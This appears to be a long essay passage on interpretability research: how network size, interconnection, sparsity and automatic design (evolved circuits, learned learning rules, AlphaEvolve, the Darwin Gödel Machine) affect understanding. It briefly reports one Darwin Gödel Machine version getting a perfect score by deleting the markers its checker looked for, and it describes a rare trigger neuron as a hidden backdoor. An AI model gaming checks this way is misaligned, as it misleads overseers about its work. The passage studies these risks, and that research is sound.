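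Clune's forecast is more accurate for the number of parts in a computation. Larger models need more neurons per token, though this number grows more slowly than model size. The number of shared neurons may not grow as fast. At the rate Dravid and colleagues measured, a model with 36 times as many neurons would have 6 to 12 times as many shared ones, while the largest Gemma 3 model needs 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. These figures come from different models, but they suggest that explanations of larger models will rely more on neurons that have no counterpart in other models. Very simple tasks such as induction may be an exception.

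If people put in the same effort, they will understand a smaller share of a larger network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human workers would cost around $25,000. At that price per unit, testing every neuron would cost about $130,000 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and nearly $5 million for the largest. AI systems can now do much of this work, and the number of neurons in Gemma 3 grows more slowly than the number of parameters, so a company that can afford to train the model might still be able to afford to describe every neuron. Hubinger writes that Olah thought anyone willing to inspect every neuron could in principle produce a complete account of a network, even if it was as long as the code of the Linux operating system's core.

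Even if the same share of neurons can be explained at every model size, a larger model has more unexplained neurons. If 3 percent remain unexplained, that is about 1,100 neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 40,000 in the largest.

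## Does more interconnection make a network harder to understand?

Clune expected future networks to have more parts and more intricate interactions between them. Extra parts are fairly manageable, because twice as many neurons need about twice as many descriptions. Interactions can multiply much faster. A network of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets, and in the worst case any subset might do something together that none of its members does alone.

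Suppose 100 neurons form ten modules of ten, and each module affects the others only through a single output. Someone can then study each module by itself and treat the ten modules as the parts of a larger machine:

| 100 neurons | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| All interacting freely | 4,950 | about 10³⁰ |
| Inside the ten modules | 450 | 10,240 |
| Between the ten modules | 45 | 1,024 |

Modularity can still reduce the number of subsets to consider in a larger network if the modules form larger modules. For example, a network of 1,000 neurons could have 100 modules of ten neurons, arranged in ten groups of ten modules. That makes 111 small problems with 1,024 subsets each, or 113,664 subsets in all, about ten times as many as for 100 neurons arranged in modules of ten. If all 1,000 neurons interact freely, there are about 10³⁰¹ subsets.

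How fast a network gets harder to understand as it grows may therefore depend more on how its parts interact than on how many it has.

### When can people study the parts separately?

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave the classic answer in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), using the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon even out, while the rooms take much longer to match each other. Someone predicting temperatures in one room over the next hour can therefore ignore the other rooms, and a prediction for the next few days requires only the average temperature of each room.

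Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other parts affect it only through some overall quantity, such as an average.

In a neural network, layers play the role of time, so depth can turn a weak interaction into a strong one. Imagine two modules that each hold one number. At every layer, a module takes 99 percent of its new value from its own old value and 1 percent from the other module's. After L layers, the share that comes from the other module is

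(1 − 0.98ᴸ)/2

This is 1 percent after one layer, 9 percent after ten and 43 percent after a hundred. Ignoring the connection would cause little error in describing any single layer but a large error in describing the whole network. Real networks are less regular, since a ReLU can cut off a small signal and a large weight can amplify one.

Every layer of a language model reads from and adds to the same residual stream, so in principle almost any neuron can affect any neuron in a later layer. This makes language models look like poor candidates for near-decomposability, but a network may use few of these possible connections for any one answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons in ordinary language models are no larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders.

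### Computations that no single part performs

Even a computation with very few parts can be impossible to understand one part at a time. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small OpenAI model that writes Python code. The model has to track whether the variable "current" holds a set or a string of text, because Python uses different code to add to each.

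The model does this with two attention heads. A head compares a query from the present token with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens whose keys match. When the program creates the variable with "current = set()", a head in layer 4 copies the name "current" onto the token "set()". When "current" appears again much later, a head in layer 6 matches it to the name stored on "set()" and copies the variable's type to the position where the model uses it.

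Neither head keeps track of types by itself. The layer 4 head just copies a recent name. Someone who watched only the layer 6 head would see it attend to "set()" for no visible reason, because the word it is matching isn't at that position. Singh (2026) argues more generally in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that the pattern of which tokens a head attends to doesn't reliably reveal the algorithm.

The number of possible combinations of attention heads rises quickly with depth. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A researcher can describe these 144 heads one by one, but there are 9,504 pairs in which a later head might use an earlier head's output, and 380,160 such chains of three heads in different layers.

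Tools for tracing circuits can hide these chains. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a network's neurons with a larger set of features, each of which can write directly to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment on a toy model whose true circuits were known. The transcoder could rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. Suppose a model gets from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to its capital, Austin. A one-step account links Dallas straight to Austin. It predicts the right answer, but not what happens if someone changes "Texas" to "California" halfway through.

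### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Computer scientists can study how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of the network, whatever method people use. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of this problem for networks made of ordinary layers of neurons. Finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another turns out to be easy, because researchers can check the neurons one at a time, but most questions about which neurons work together are hard.

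Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small circuit that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is wrong, no algorithm can always find one in a time that grows moderately with the size of the network. Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may be impractical. A network with a hundred input units that are each on or off has about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

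Accepting an imperfect answer doesn't make the problem much easier. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and several kinds that are only probably right. Restricting the problem to shallow networks doesn't help either.

One reason for the difficulty is redundancy. Suppose either of two neurons, A and B, is enough to produce an answer. Deleting only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one neuron at a time will conclude that both are useless, even though deleting both destroys the answer. If more neurons can serve as backups, the researcher may have to test larger and larger groups.

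Adolfi and colleagues identify an easier goal, which is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. One way to find such a circuit is to delete neurons one at a time, in any order. If the network starts with the right answer and ends with a wrong one, some deletion must have changed the answer from right to wrong. The neurons that remained just before that deletion form a working circuit, and the neuron deleted next is essential to it. This takes at most one test per neuron. But the circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons, and a different order may lead to a different circuit. In the example above, deleting A first leaves B as the essential neuron, and deleting B first leaves A.

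Popular methods for finding circuits also remove one component at a time. Adolfi and colleagues think this is why such methods often find something useful, but also why the circuits they find tend to be larger than necessary and to fail on new inputs.

An earlier paper, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), examines questions about inputs, such as what is the smallest change to an input that would change the output. It shows that this question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if a standard kind of assumption about complexity holds. This is compatible with the finding that shallow networks are hard too, because the deeper ones belong to a harder class. The result supports the common belief that depth makes networks more opaque, but it does not directly concern circuits.

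All of these proofs concern the worst case. They show that any efficient method would fail on some networks, but those networks may be very unusual. Barceló and colleagues, for example, use the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 if all three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Combining such neurons can produce a network that encodes a hard logic puzzle, and explaining the network then requires solving the puzzle. Training on photographs or text may never produce a network like this.

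Engineers also solve many large NP-complete problems in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that their one-input version can be translated into the problem of satisfying a logical formula, which is the best studied of these and has good software for solving it. They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, though they think the evidence so far is against it. This seems a little too pessimistic, given how cleanly researchers separated the clock-addition network into parts. But the proofs show that no method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, so researchers need to find networks with a helpful structure or train networks to have one.

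### Making connections expensive

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small networks in a computer simulation. Each network received a few pixels on the left and a few on the right, and had to detect whether both sides contained a certain kind of pattern. When networks reproduced based only on performance, evolution mostly produced networks that mixed the two sides from the start. When networks with fewer connections also had an advantage, many evolved one module for the left and another for the right, and combined the results at the end. These networks also adapted faster to new tasks.

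So a network may be tangled simply because nothing discourages extra connections. This is relevant to Clune's later forecast because an algorithm that designs networks could penalize them. However, the evolved networks were tiny, and their task had an obvious division into left and right, while it is much less obvious how to divide up the ability to write an essay.

Satvik Golechha and colleagues tried a similar idea with ordinary training in *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025). They found clusters in normally trained networks interact heavily, then added a penalty for connections between clusters. The resulting networks had smaller and more separate circuits.

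Simplifying the connections of a trained network may not be enough to make it easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image-recognition transformer, which means removing some of its weights, made the remaining weights more modular but not the computation.

### Transformers with almost no connections

Gao's team at OpenAI ran the most thorough experiment on connectivity so far. They trained transformers resembling GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. The share of weights it kept fell during the first half of training, from all of them to as few as one in 1,000. A weight set to zero could return if later steps made it large enough.

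With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. It also removes most of the interference weights that Turner and colleagues described, since a connection that does nothing useful is unlikely to remain. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents the method's main attraction as a straightforward way to be certain that parts interact sparsely.

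To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The algorithm froze every other part of the model at its average activation, so that those parts could not react to the input. The team measured a circuit's size by its number of connections, or edges, and averaged this over the tasks.

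Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit for a task ruined performance on that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine edges. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to choose the closing one. The four main components have 41 edges in total, including those outside the circuit, so a person could plausibly trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

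A circuit for nested lists is less tidy, but studying it helped the team predict one of the model's mistakes. In Python, a list inside a list needs two closing brackets. The model has a signal for opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the preceding tokens. A high average indicates a nested list. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and two among a hundred give 0.02. The team therefore predicted that the model would leave out the second closing bracket in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a related method.

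Pomerleau lacked this kind of understanding when his Humvee reached the bridge. It lets people predict a failure before anyone has seen it. But the six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and other parts the team left out of its description add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

### What happens when the sparse models grow?

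The experiment separates size from interconnection, which Clune's forecast combined. Gao and colleagues could widen a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights. If 10,000 neurons share a million connections, each neuron receives 100 on average, but if 100,000 neurons share them, each receives 10.

The wider models predicted code better and also had smaller circuits. Making a model sparser without widening it gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Longer training improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. In these models, extra neurons helped as long as they didn't bring extra connections. One explanation is that a wider network has more ways to arrange the same number of connections, so it can give each concept its own place.

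Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Better training methods could reduce some of this gap, but much of it comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights scattered among zeros don't form blocks. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

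Researchers hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. In early tests, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with translators that convert the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on the punctuation at the end of a line of code, worked less well.

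The tasks are also very simple, and the team chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. In more complex circuits, concepts were still somewhat spread across several neurons that also did other things. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description, which also worried Lillicrap and Kording.

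### Are the small circuits real?

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full network relies on. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the OpenAI team's main results and presents evidence that the extracted circuits differ from what the models compute. This could happen because the search rewards any small set of parts that gets the answers right while the rest of the network is frozen. There can be many such sets, as with the 85 working sub-networks in the tiny XOR network. Deleting the circuit from the full network is a useful check of whether its parts are needed, but it doesn't show that they work together as the diagram suggests.

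Redundancy is a problem here too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examines circuits for 16 prompts in a different sparse model, trained on children's stories. For 14 of the prompts, a circuit of 20 neurons gave the right word at least 95 percent of its original probability. Deleting the circuit from the full model typically cut the word's probability to about 12 percent of the original. For some prompts, however, the word kept much of its probability, presumably because other neurons could also produce it. Understanding the circuit for one of those prompts would then explain only one of the ways the model can produce the word.

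Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights over all the text a model normally handles, rather than on a chosen task. They ask whether one can explain when a given weight matters. They delete the weight, find the places where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75 percent of the damage, restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply undoes no more than 25 percent, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

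| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia 70M) | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. Among the weights that affected predictions most, about a quarter in the sparse models had one. At least 85 percent of the connections in even the best model have no short explanation of this kind, even though the sparse models are small and researchers built them to be readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test only weights in the layers of neurons, and they test whether a rule predicts when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

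### Experts, loops and groups of models

A mixture of experts is a less compute-intensive way to limit interaction, because the router leaves most experts inactive on each token. Gao and colleagues think this might let a network have more connections without making its computations harder to separate.

There are still many possible combinations of experts. A layer that selects eight of 64 experts can do so in about 4.4 billion ways, and the next layer selects again. Understanding the network therefore requires explaining the router as well as the experts.

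Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Researchers often call a neuron selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. inneratom-ai found that neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, the team replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items. The neurons then looked almost as selective, which means that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

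For example, a neuron that responds to both brackets and the word "bank" will look like a pure bracket neuron if its expert receives only computer code. In a sense it is one, because "bank" never reaches it under normal conditions. But this explanation depends on the router, and an unusual prompt might send "bank" to that expert. The team hasn't run this check on the Qwen model that Goodfire tested. The result may be different there, because that model's choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

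Looped networks pass their activations through the same layers several times. For a given depth, they have fewer weights to describe, but their layers interact in more ways. In an ordinary four-layer network, information flows only forwards, so there are six pairs of layers in which one can affect the other. If the four layers are looped, each can affect all four on the next pass, including itself, which makes 16 pairs. The same weight may also do different jobs on different passes. ARC's unsolved 432-parameter network reuses its weights in a similar way.

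Combining whole models raises the same issue on a larger scale. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study groups of models that vote on an answer. They prove that explaining the decisions of just two linear models together can be intractable, although many questions about one are easy. With one weighted sum, it is simple to check whether a few known inputs guarantee the answer by setting every other input to the value that counts most against that answer and seeing whether the answer changes. With two weighted sums, the same input value can count against the answer in one and for it in the other, so the worst combination is no longer obvious.

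Small groups of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, stay tractable. Groups of neural networks are no harder to understand in this formal sense than a single network, but only because a single network is already so hard. Bassan and colleagues consider models that work separately until they vote. AI agents that send each other messages interact far more, since one agent's output becomes another's input. People can read these messages more easily than activations, but a message may not contain everything that led the agent to write it.

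### Could large systems be simpler from a distance?

So far, more interaction has meant more to explain, but an example from physics suggests that this need not always be true. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules that constantly collide, yet we can calculate its pressure from its temperature, volume and number of molecules, without tracking the collisions.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) aims to find descriptions like this for neural networks. It borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to relate a system's fine details to its large-scale behaviour. A physicist averages over the smallest details, rewrites the theory in terms of the averages, and repeats the process. With each repetition, some quantities matter more and others matter less, until often only a few still matter.

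Sparse autoencoders already show something similar. A short list of features may contain one for scientists in general, and a longer list may divide it into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Someone who wants to know whether a text is about science could stop at the general feature. But according to Greenspan and colleagues, there is no guarantee about the details that such a description leaves out. They want to be able to prove that, given the coarse description, no change in the remaining details can alter a given behaviour by more than a certain amount, a property they call separation of scales.

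It resembles Simon's condition that distant parts affect each other only through an average, but it also limits the error. If it held for a dangerous behaviour, researchers could rule that behaviour out while leaving most of the network unexplained. More interaction might then even help, because fluctuations in many parts can cancel out, as they do in ARC's wide random networks.

Trained networks are the harder case because averages can miss a specific pattern. Suppose a network behaves normally unless 20 particular inputs are all 1. A single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19), can detect this. If the inputs are random, the neuron will activate in about one in a million cases and barely affect any average. But it could completely change what the network does when it activates, and anyone who knew about it could trigger it on purpose.

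Greenspan and colleagues recognise this danger and several others. In physics, distance or energy provides a natural scale, but nobody knows the equivalent in a neural network. Many systems can't be simplified in this way. The methods may also need too much computation to use on the largest models, and guarantees that hold in idealised cases may weaken in real ones. The researchers expect to establish separation of scales first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They have yet to build the general tool they propose.

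## Is automatically designed AI harder to understand?

People chose the layout and training method of nearly every network discussed so far. Clune's argument is about what changes when an algorithm chooses them instead. He granted that an AI-GA would probably produce the more opaque system. There is some evidence for that, but also evidence against it, including a study he co-wrote in 2025.

### What would an AI-GA hide?

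Ordinary training already hides a good deal, because nobody chooses the weights. An AI-GA would leave that problem as it is and add others:

| | Ordinary training | AI-GA |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training sets them | Training sets them |
| Architecture | People choose it | A search finds it |
| Learning rule | People write it as a formula | A search finds it, perhaps as another network |
| Training environments | People collect or build them | An algorithm invents them |

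Weights make up nearly all of a large model, so most of the difficulties in the earlier sections would affect both kinds of AI. *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that they would affect even an AI that began as a short, elegant program. It cites a proof by the computer scientist Shane Legg that a program able to learn sequences up to some complexity must be about that complex itself. On this view, a short program must absorb a lot of information before it becomes intelligent, and by then it looks like noise to a reader.

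People could still print out an architecture, a learning rule or a training environment that an algorithm had found, but they would lack the reasons for it, which help an investigator know where to look. Clune describes a method for shifting or resizing an image before examining it. Researchers can build this in as a separate module, but a network could also learn to do it without one. He lists planning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking, among the things that an AI-GA might learn for itself. Someone inspecting the product of an AI-GA may not know whether it has a planner, whereas someone who had installed one would know where the planning should happen.

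A network is also harder to understand when its training environment is unfamiliar to people. Pomerleau could make sense of his steering network's mistake at the bridge because he knew what roads look like. Clune's team at Uber trained one network to generate training images for another. The second network learned to recognise real handwritten digits from these images, although many of them did not look like digits to people. An engineer could store the images and experiment with them, but could not tell by looking at them what a network would learn from them.

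The purpose of the training can be unclear too. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts directed search with open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a fixed target. Researchers who want an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is only a guess about the conditions in which something useful might appear. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced intelligent people who use birth control. Knowing exactly what a search rewards may therefore not help much in predicting what its products will try to do. The paper leaves open whether anyone can control such a search, since its results may follow patterns that nobody has found yet.

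### A chip that nobody designed

The best-known example of automatic design producing something hard to understand is an electronic circuit from the 1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson evolved it at the University of Sussex on a chip whose cells a computer can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal by outputting 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other.

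The task is hard because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower signal lasts a millisecond. An engineer would normally add a clock, but the circuit had none and could use only 100 cells.

A string of 1,800 bits specified the wiring. Thompson's program started with 50 random strings and tested each one on the real chip for five seconds. It then combined and mutated the better strings to make a new generation. After 5,000 generations, or about two weeks of testing, the circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see.

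He then froze cells at constant values to find out which mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet freezing that cell badly degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit had also adapted to its surroundings. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, and when he moved it to another part of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7 percent.

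Later probing showed that all detectable activity in the circuit stopped within about 20 nanoseconds of the input signal going high. When the signal dropped again, the circuit settled within 200 nanoseconds on an output that depended on how long the signal had been high. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate components could do this. One guess is that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged while the signal was high.

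But the investigators also learned from the same probing that each high half of the input wave reset the circuit to the same logical state, so it was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after running normally for a long time. They did not need to understand the timing mechanism to establish this.

Thompson explains the strangeness by comparing evolution with design. Engineers divide a system into parts they can understand and restrict how those parts interact, then do the same at the next level up. This resembles the near-decomposability Simon described. Engineers need these restrictions to work out what the system will do, but evolution can work without them because it tests whole circuits.

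The chip is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears, for two reasons. First, its hidden interactions were physical and could not be read from the 1,800 bits, whereas a neural network runs on hardware that engineers built to prevent such effects, so every number that matters can be read. Second, the chip shows the difference between human design and automatic search, but both of Clune's paths use automatic search to set the weights.

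### Products without explanations

*Search versus design* turns Thompson's contrast into a general argument about trust. Good designers produce an object and a simple, accurate story about it. A programmer can use a database without knowing how it stores each bit, because the story about rows and tables is enough. If the programmer doubts that story, they can look inside the database and find smaller parts, each with its own story.

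The essay gives a hypothetical example of a network trained to sort lists of whole numbers for a system where one mistake would kill people. The network passes every test, but nothing guarantees that it can sort a list longer than those in the tests. To trust it, somebody would have to take it apart and work out which method it uses. In a well-written sorting program, the programmer has already divided the method into parts that other people can check.

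According to the essay, a search produces a network but no explanation of its design. Most possible networks are hard to follow, as are most programs that would run at all, so a search that rewards only performance is unlikely to find one of the few that people can understand.

This is a good reason to expect opacity by default, but searches don't pick at random from all possible designs. Ordinary training found a neat trigonometric method for clock addition, and evolution found separate modules when connections were penalized. Human researchers can't always explain their designs either. According to Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), people design learning rules by laborious trial and error, guided by experiments, theory and intuition. A researcher who tries 20 settings and keeps the best is doing a small search, and may be no better able to explain the result than if a computer had done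 it.

### Learning rules that are networks

Oh and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, provide the clearest case of extra opacity in modern AI. Their work, published in Nature, is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A classic learning rule updates the agent's estimate V of how much reward it can expect from a situation s:

new V(s) = V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

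A person can state the purpose of every term in this rule: r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it reaches next, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the next situation is worth 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The reward and the next situation together suggest a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is 5 more than the old estimate, so the rule raises the estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 5.5.

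DiscoRL, the rule that Oh and colleagues found, replaces such formulas with a neural network, the meta-network, which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The meta-network starts out random, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. As many agents learn from it in different environments, the system adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. After many rounds, the rule matched or outperformed leading human-designed rules on several difficult benchmarks, and it also worked in environments it had not been trained on.

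Nobody can read DiscoRL's learning rule as a formula. Some of its agents' outputs are also harder to interpret. In an ordinary agent, the output V is a prediction of future reward, and an investigator can rely on that. DiscoRL's agents make additional predictions whose meaning nobody specified. The team later found that these predictions carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent would be in its future choices.

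Even when the training rule is opaque, researchers can study the finished agent's weights and activations as they would any other network's. But they lose some ability to predict what training will produce. Nanda and colleagues, for example, could explain why their clock-addition network dropped its memorised answers, because they knew that the training rule penalised large weights. An opaque rule would matter more if an AI kept using it to learn after release.

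Learned rules can sometimes be turned into formulas. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), researchers learned one component of a reinforcement-learning rule inside a framework with known mathematical guarantees. They then used an analysis of the result to write a new rule as an explicit formula. Both the learned rule and the formula achieved state-of-the-art results in simulated physical environments. The analysis was easier than interpreting DiscoRL would be, because the computer chose only one component.

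### How much could a search invent?

Some people doubt that an automatic search could ever produce a learning algorithm that people wouldn't recognise, because they think the search would gain too little information. To score one learning rule, a computer has to train at least one agent with it, which is slow. Picking the best of N candidates provides only log₂N bits of information, so a million training runs provide about 20 bits, barely more than one 16-bit weight holds. A search can gather more by building on earlier winners, but each stage takes a lot of computation.

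On this view, automatic search is good for filling gaps in a human design. One search for reinforcement-learning rules produced a formula that a sceptic estimates contains at most about 104 bits, and the researchers explained it easily. The program around that formula probably took thousands of lines of human-written code. The sceptics accept that the trained weights will be inscrutable, but they deny that people could build an AI based on, say, trial-and-error learning with planning and not know that it works this way.

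DiscoRL weakens the argument because its search doesn't rely on scores alone. After each round, it calculates how to change every parameter in the meta-network, which supplies far more than 20 bits. But the sceptics are right about the overall design. People decided that agents would make predictions, receive rewards and reduce a loss, and the search could not change that. So we know that DiscoRL's rule is for reinforcement learning, even though we can't read it.

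Another reply, which Thompson's chip suggests, is that very little information can baffle people. His whole circuit took 1,800 bits, and ARC's unsolved network has at most 13,824. The 104-bit formula was easy to read because its pieces were familiar mathematical operations. Wiring described in the same number of bits might have been much harder to follow.

The language model GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The procedure it uses to do this emerged from ordinary training on text. Nobody wrote it, and no outer search looked for it. Sceptics say that such learning is shallow, and that an AI has to change its weights to build new ideas on top of other new ideas. Others think an external memory might be enough. If it is, even the manual path can produce a learning algorithm that nobody designed, which makes the two paths more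 alike.

### Searches that leave readable code

A search can also work on computer programs instead of weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, starts with a program and a way to score it. A language model generates new versions of the code, the system runs and scores them, and the best become starting points for more changes. The result is a program that a programmer can read.

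The Darwin Gödel Machine, released the same year by Clune's group and the company Sakana AI, does this with an AI agent that writes software. The agent edits its own code, and an archive keeps many old versions so that later attempts can branch from them. The agent's score on a test of fixing real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. Anyone can trace the best-scoring version back through the archive, one edit at a time.

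Such a history helps people find out how something works. The people who probed Thompson's chip went back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency, because its behaviour was simpler. Clune hoped for a related benefit from AI-GAs. If they produced many different general AIs, people could compare them to see which parts are necessary for intelligence and which are accidents.

The archive has also exposed cheating. The researchers wanted the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which agents falsely claimed to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that their checker searched for. The edit was visible in the code, though it would be hard to find in a table of weights.

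These systems blur the distinction that *Search versus design* draws. They use trial and error, but their suggestions come from a model trained on human code, which has named functions and comments, so the resulting programs tend to come with stories. But a story has to be accurate as well as simple, and a search that rewards only performance does nothing to keep comments accurate when the code changes.

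People may also understand a piece of code without knowing why it works. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve found new ways of learning to play games with hidden information, such as poker, and calls some of the mechanisms non-intuitive. One discovery is a variant of regret minimization, in which a player tracks how much better each alternative action would have done. The new version discounts these records according to how volatile they are. A programmer can follow each step and still need a mathematical explanation of why it beats the older versions.

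The amount of code is another obstacle. If a search makes a thousand edits of 20 lines each, a reviewer has 20,000 lines to read, and the effect of an edit may depend on several earlier ones. Reviewers will probably read the final program and skip most of the history, unless something goes wrong or they get help from another AI.

Much of an automatically designed system may be neural network weights rather than readable code. The Darwin Gödel Machine made readable edits to an agent's tools and instructions, but the language model they were built around stayed the same and was still hard to interpret. AlphaEvolve can produce programs that contain no neural network, such as a scheduling rule, but if it improves a program that trains a network, the network's weights will be just as hard to read as before.

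A fair comparison would use both kinds of search on the same problem. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to compare learned networks with code suggested by language models, and noted a severe lack of earlier comparisons. For now, whether an algorithm is a network or a program seems to matter more for readability than whether a person or a search made it.

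### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence against Clune's assumption by comparing the weights of two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. One network came from an open-ended search and the other from gradient descent, the usual way of training a network.

Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the whole picture. This helps with interpretability because the picture shows everything the network does, and researchers can draw each hidden neuron's activation in the same way.

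The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site made new images by mutating the networks that generated them. The networks started small and gradually gained neurons and connections. Nobody had to aim for a skull, and in the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared early, then something like a face, and later the skull.

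To make the second skull, Kumar and colleagues first rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network with the same layers, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

In the Picbreeder network, the neurons' symmetric patterns appear early and last through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. The whole network has only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network has a patchwork of many more, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the final layer.

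The team then changed one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight produced meaningless distortions that usually broke the picture's symmetry.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let x be the horizontal position, with 0 in the middle. A neuron that computes e^(−x²) gives the same value on both sides, so a single weight w controls both. A network can also use one neuron for each side, with separate weights a and b, and it will be symmetric only as long as those weights are equal:

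| Network | Weights | Left, x = −1 | Right, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w·e^(−x²) | w = 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| w·e^(−x²) | w = 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1 |
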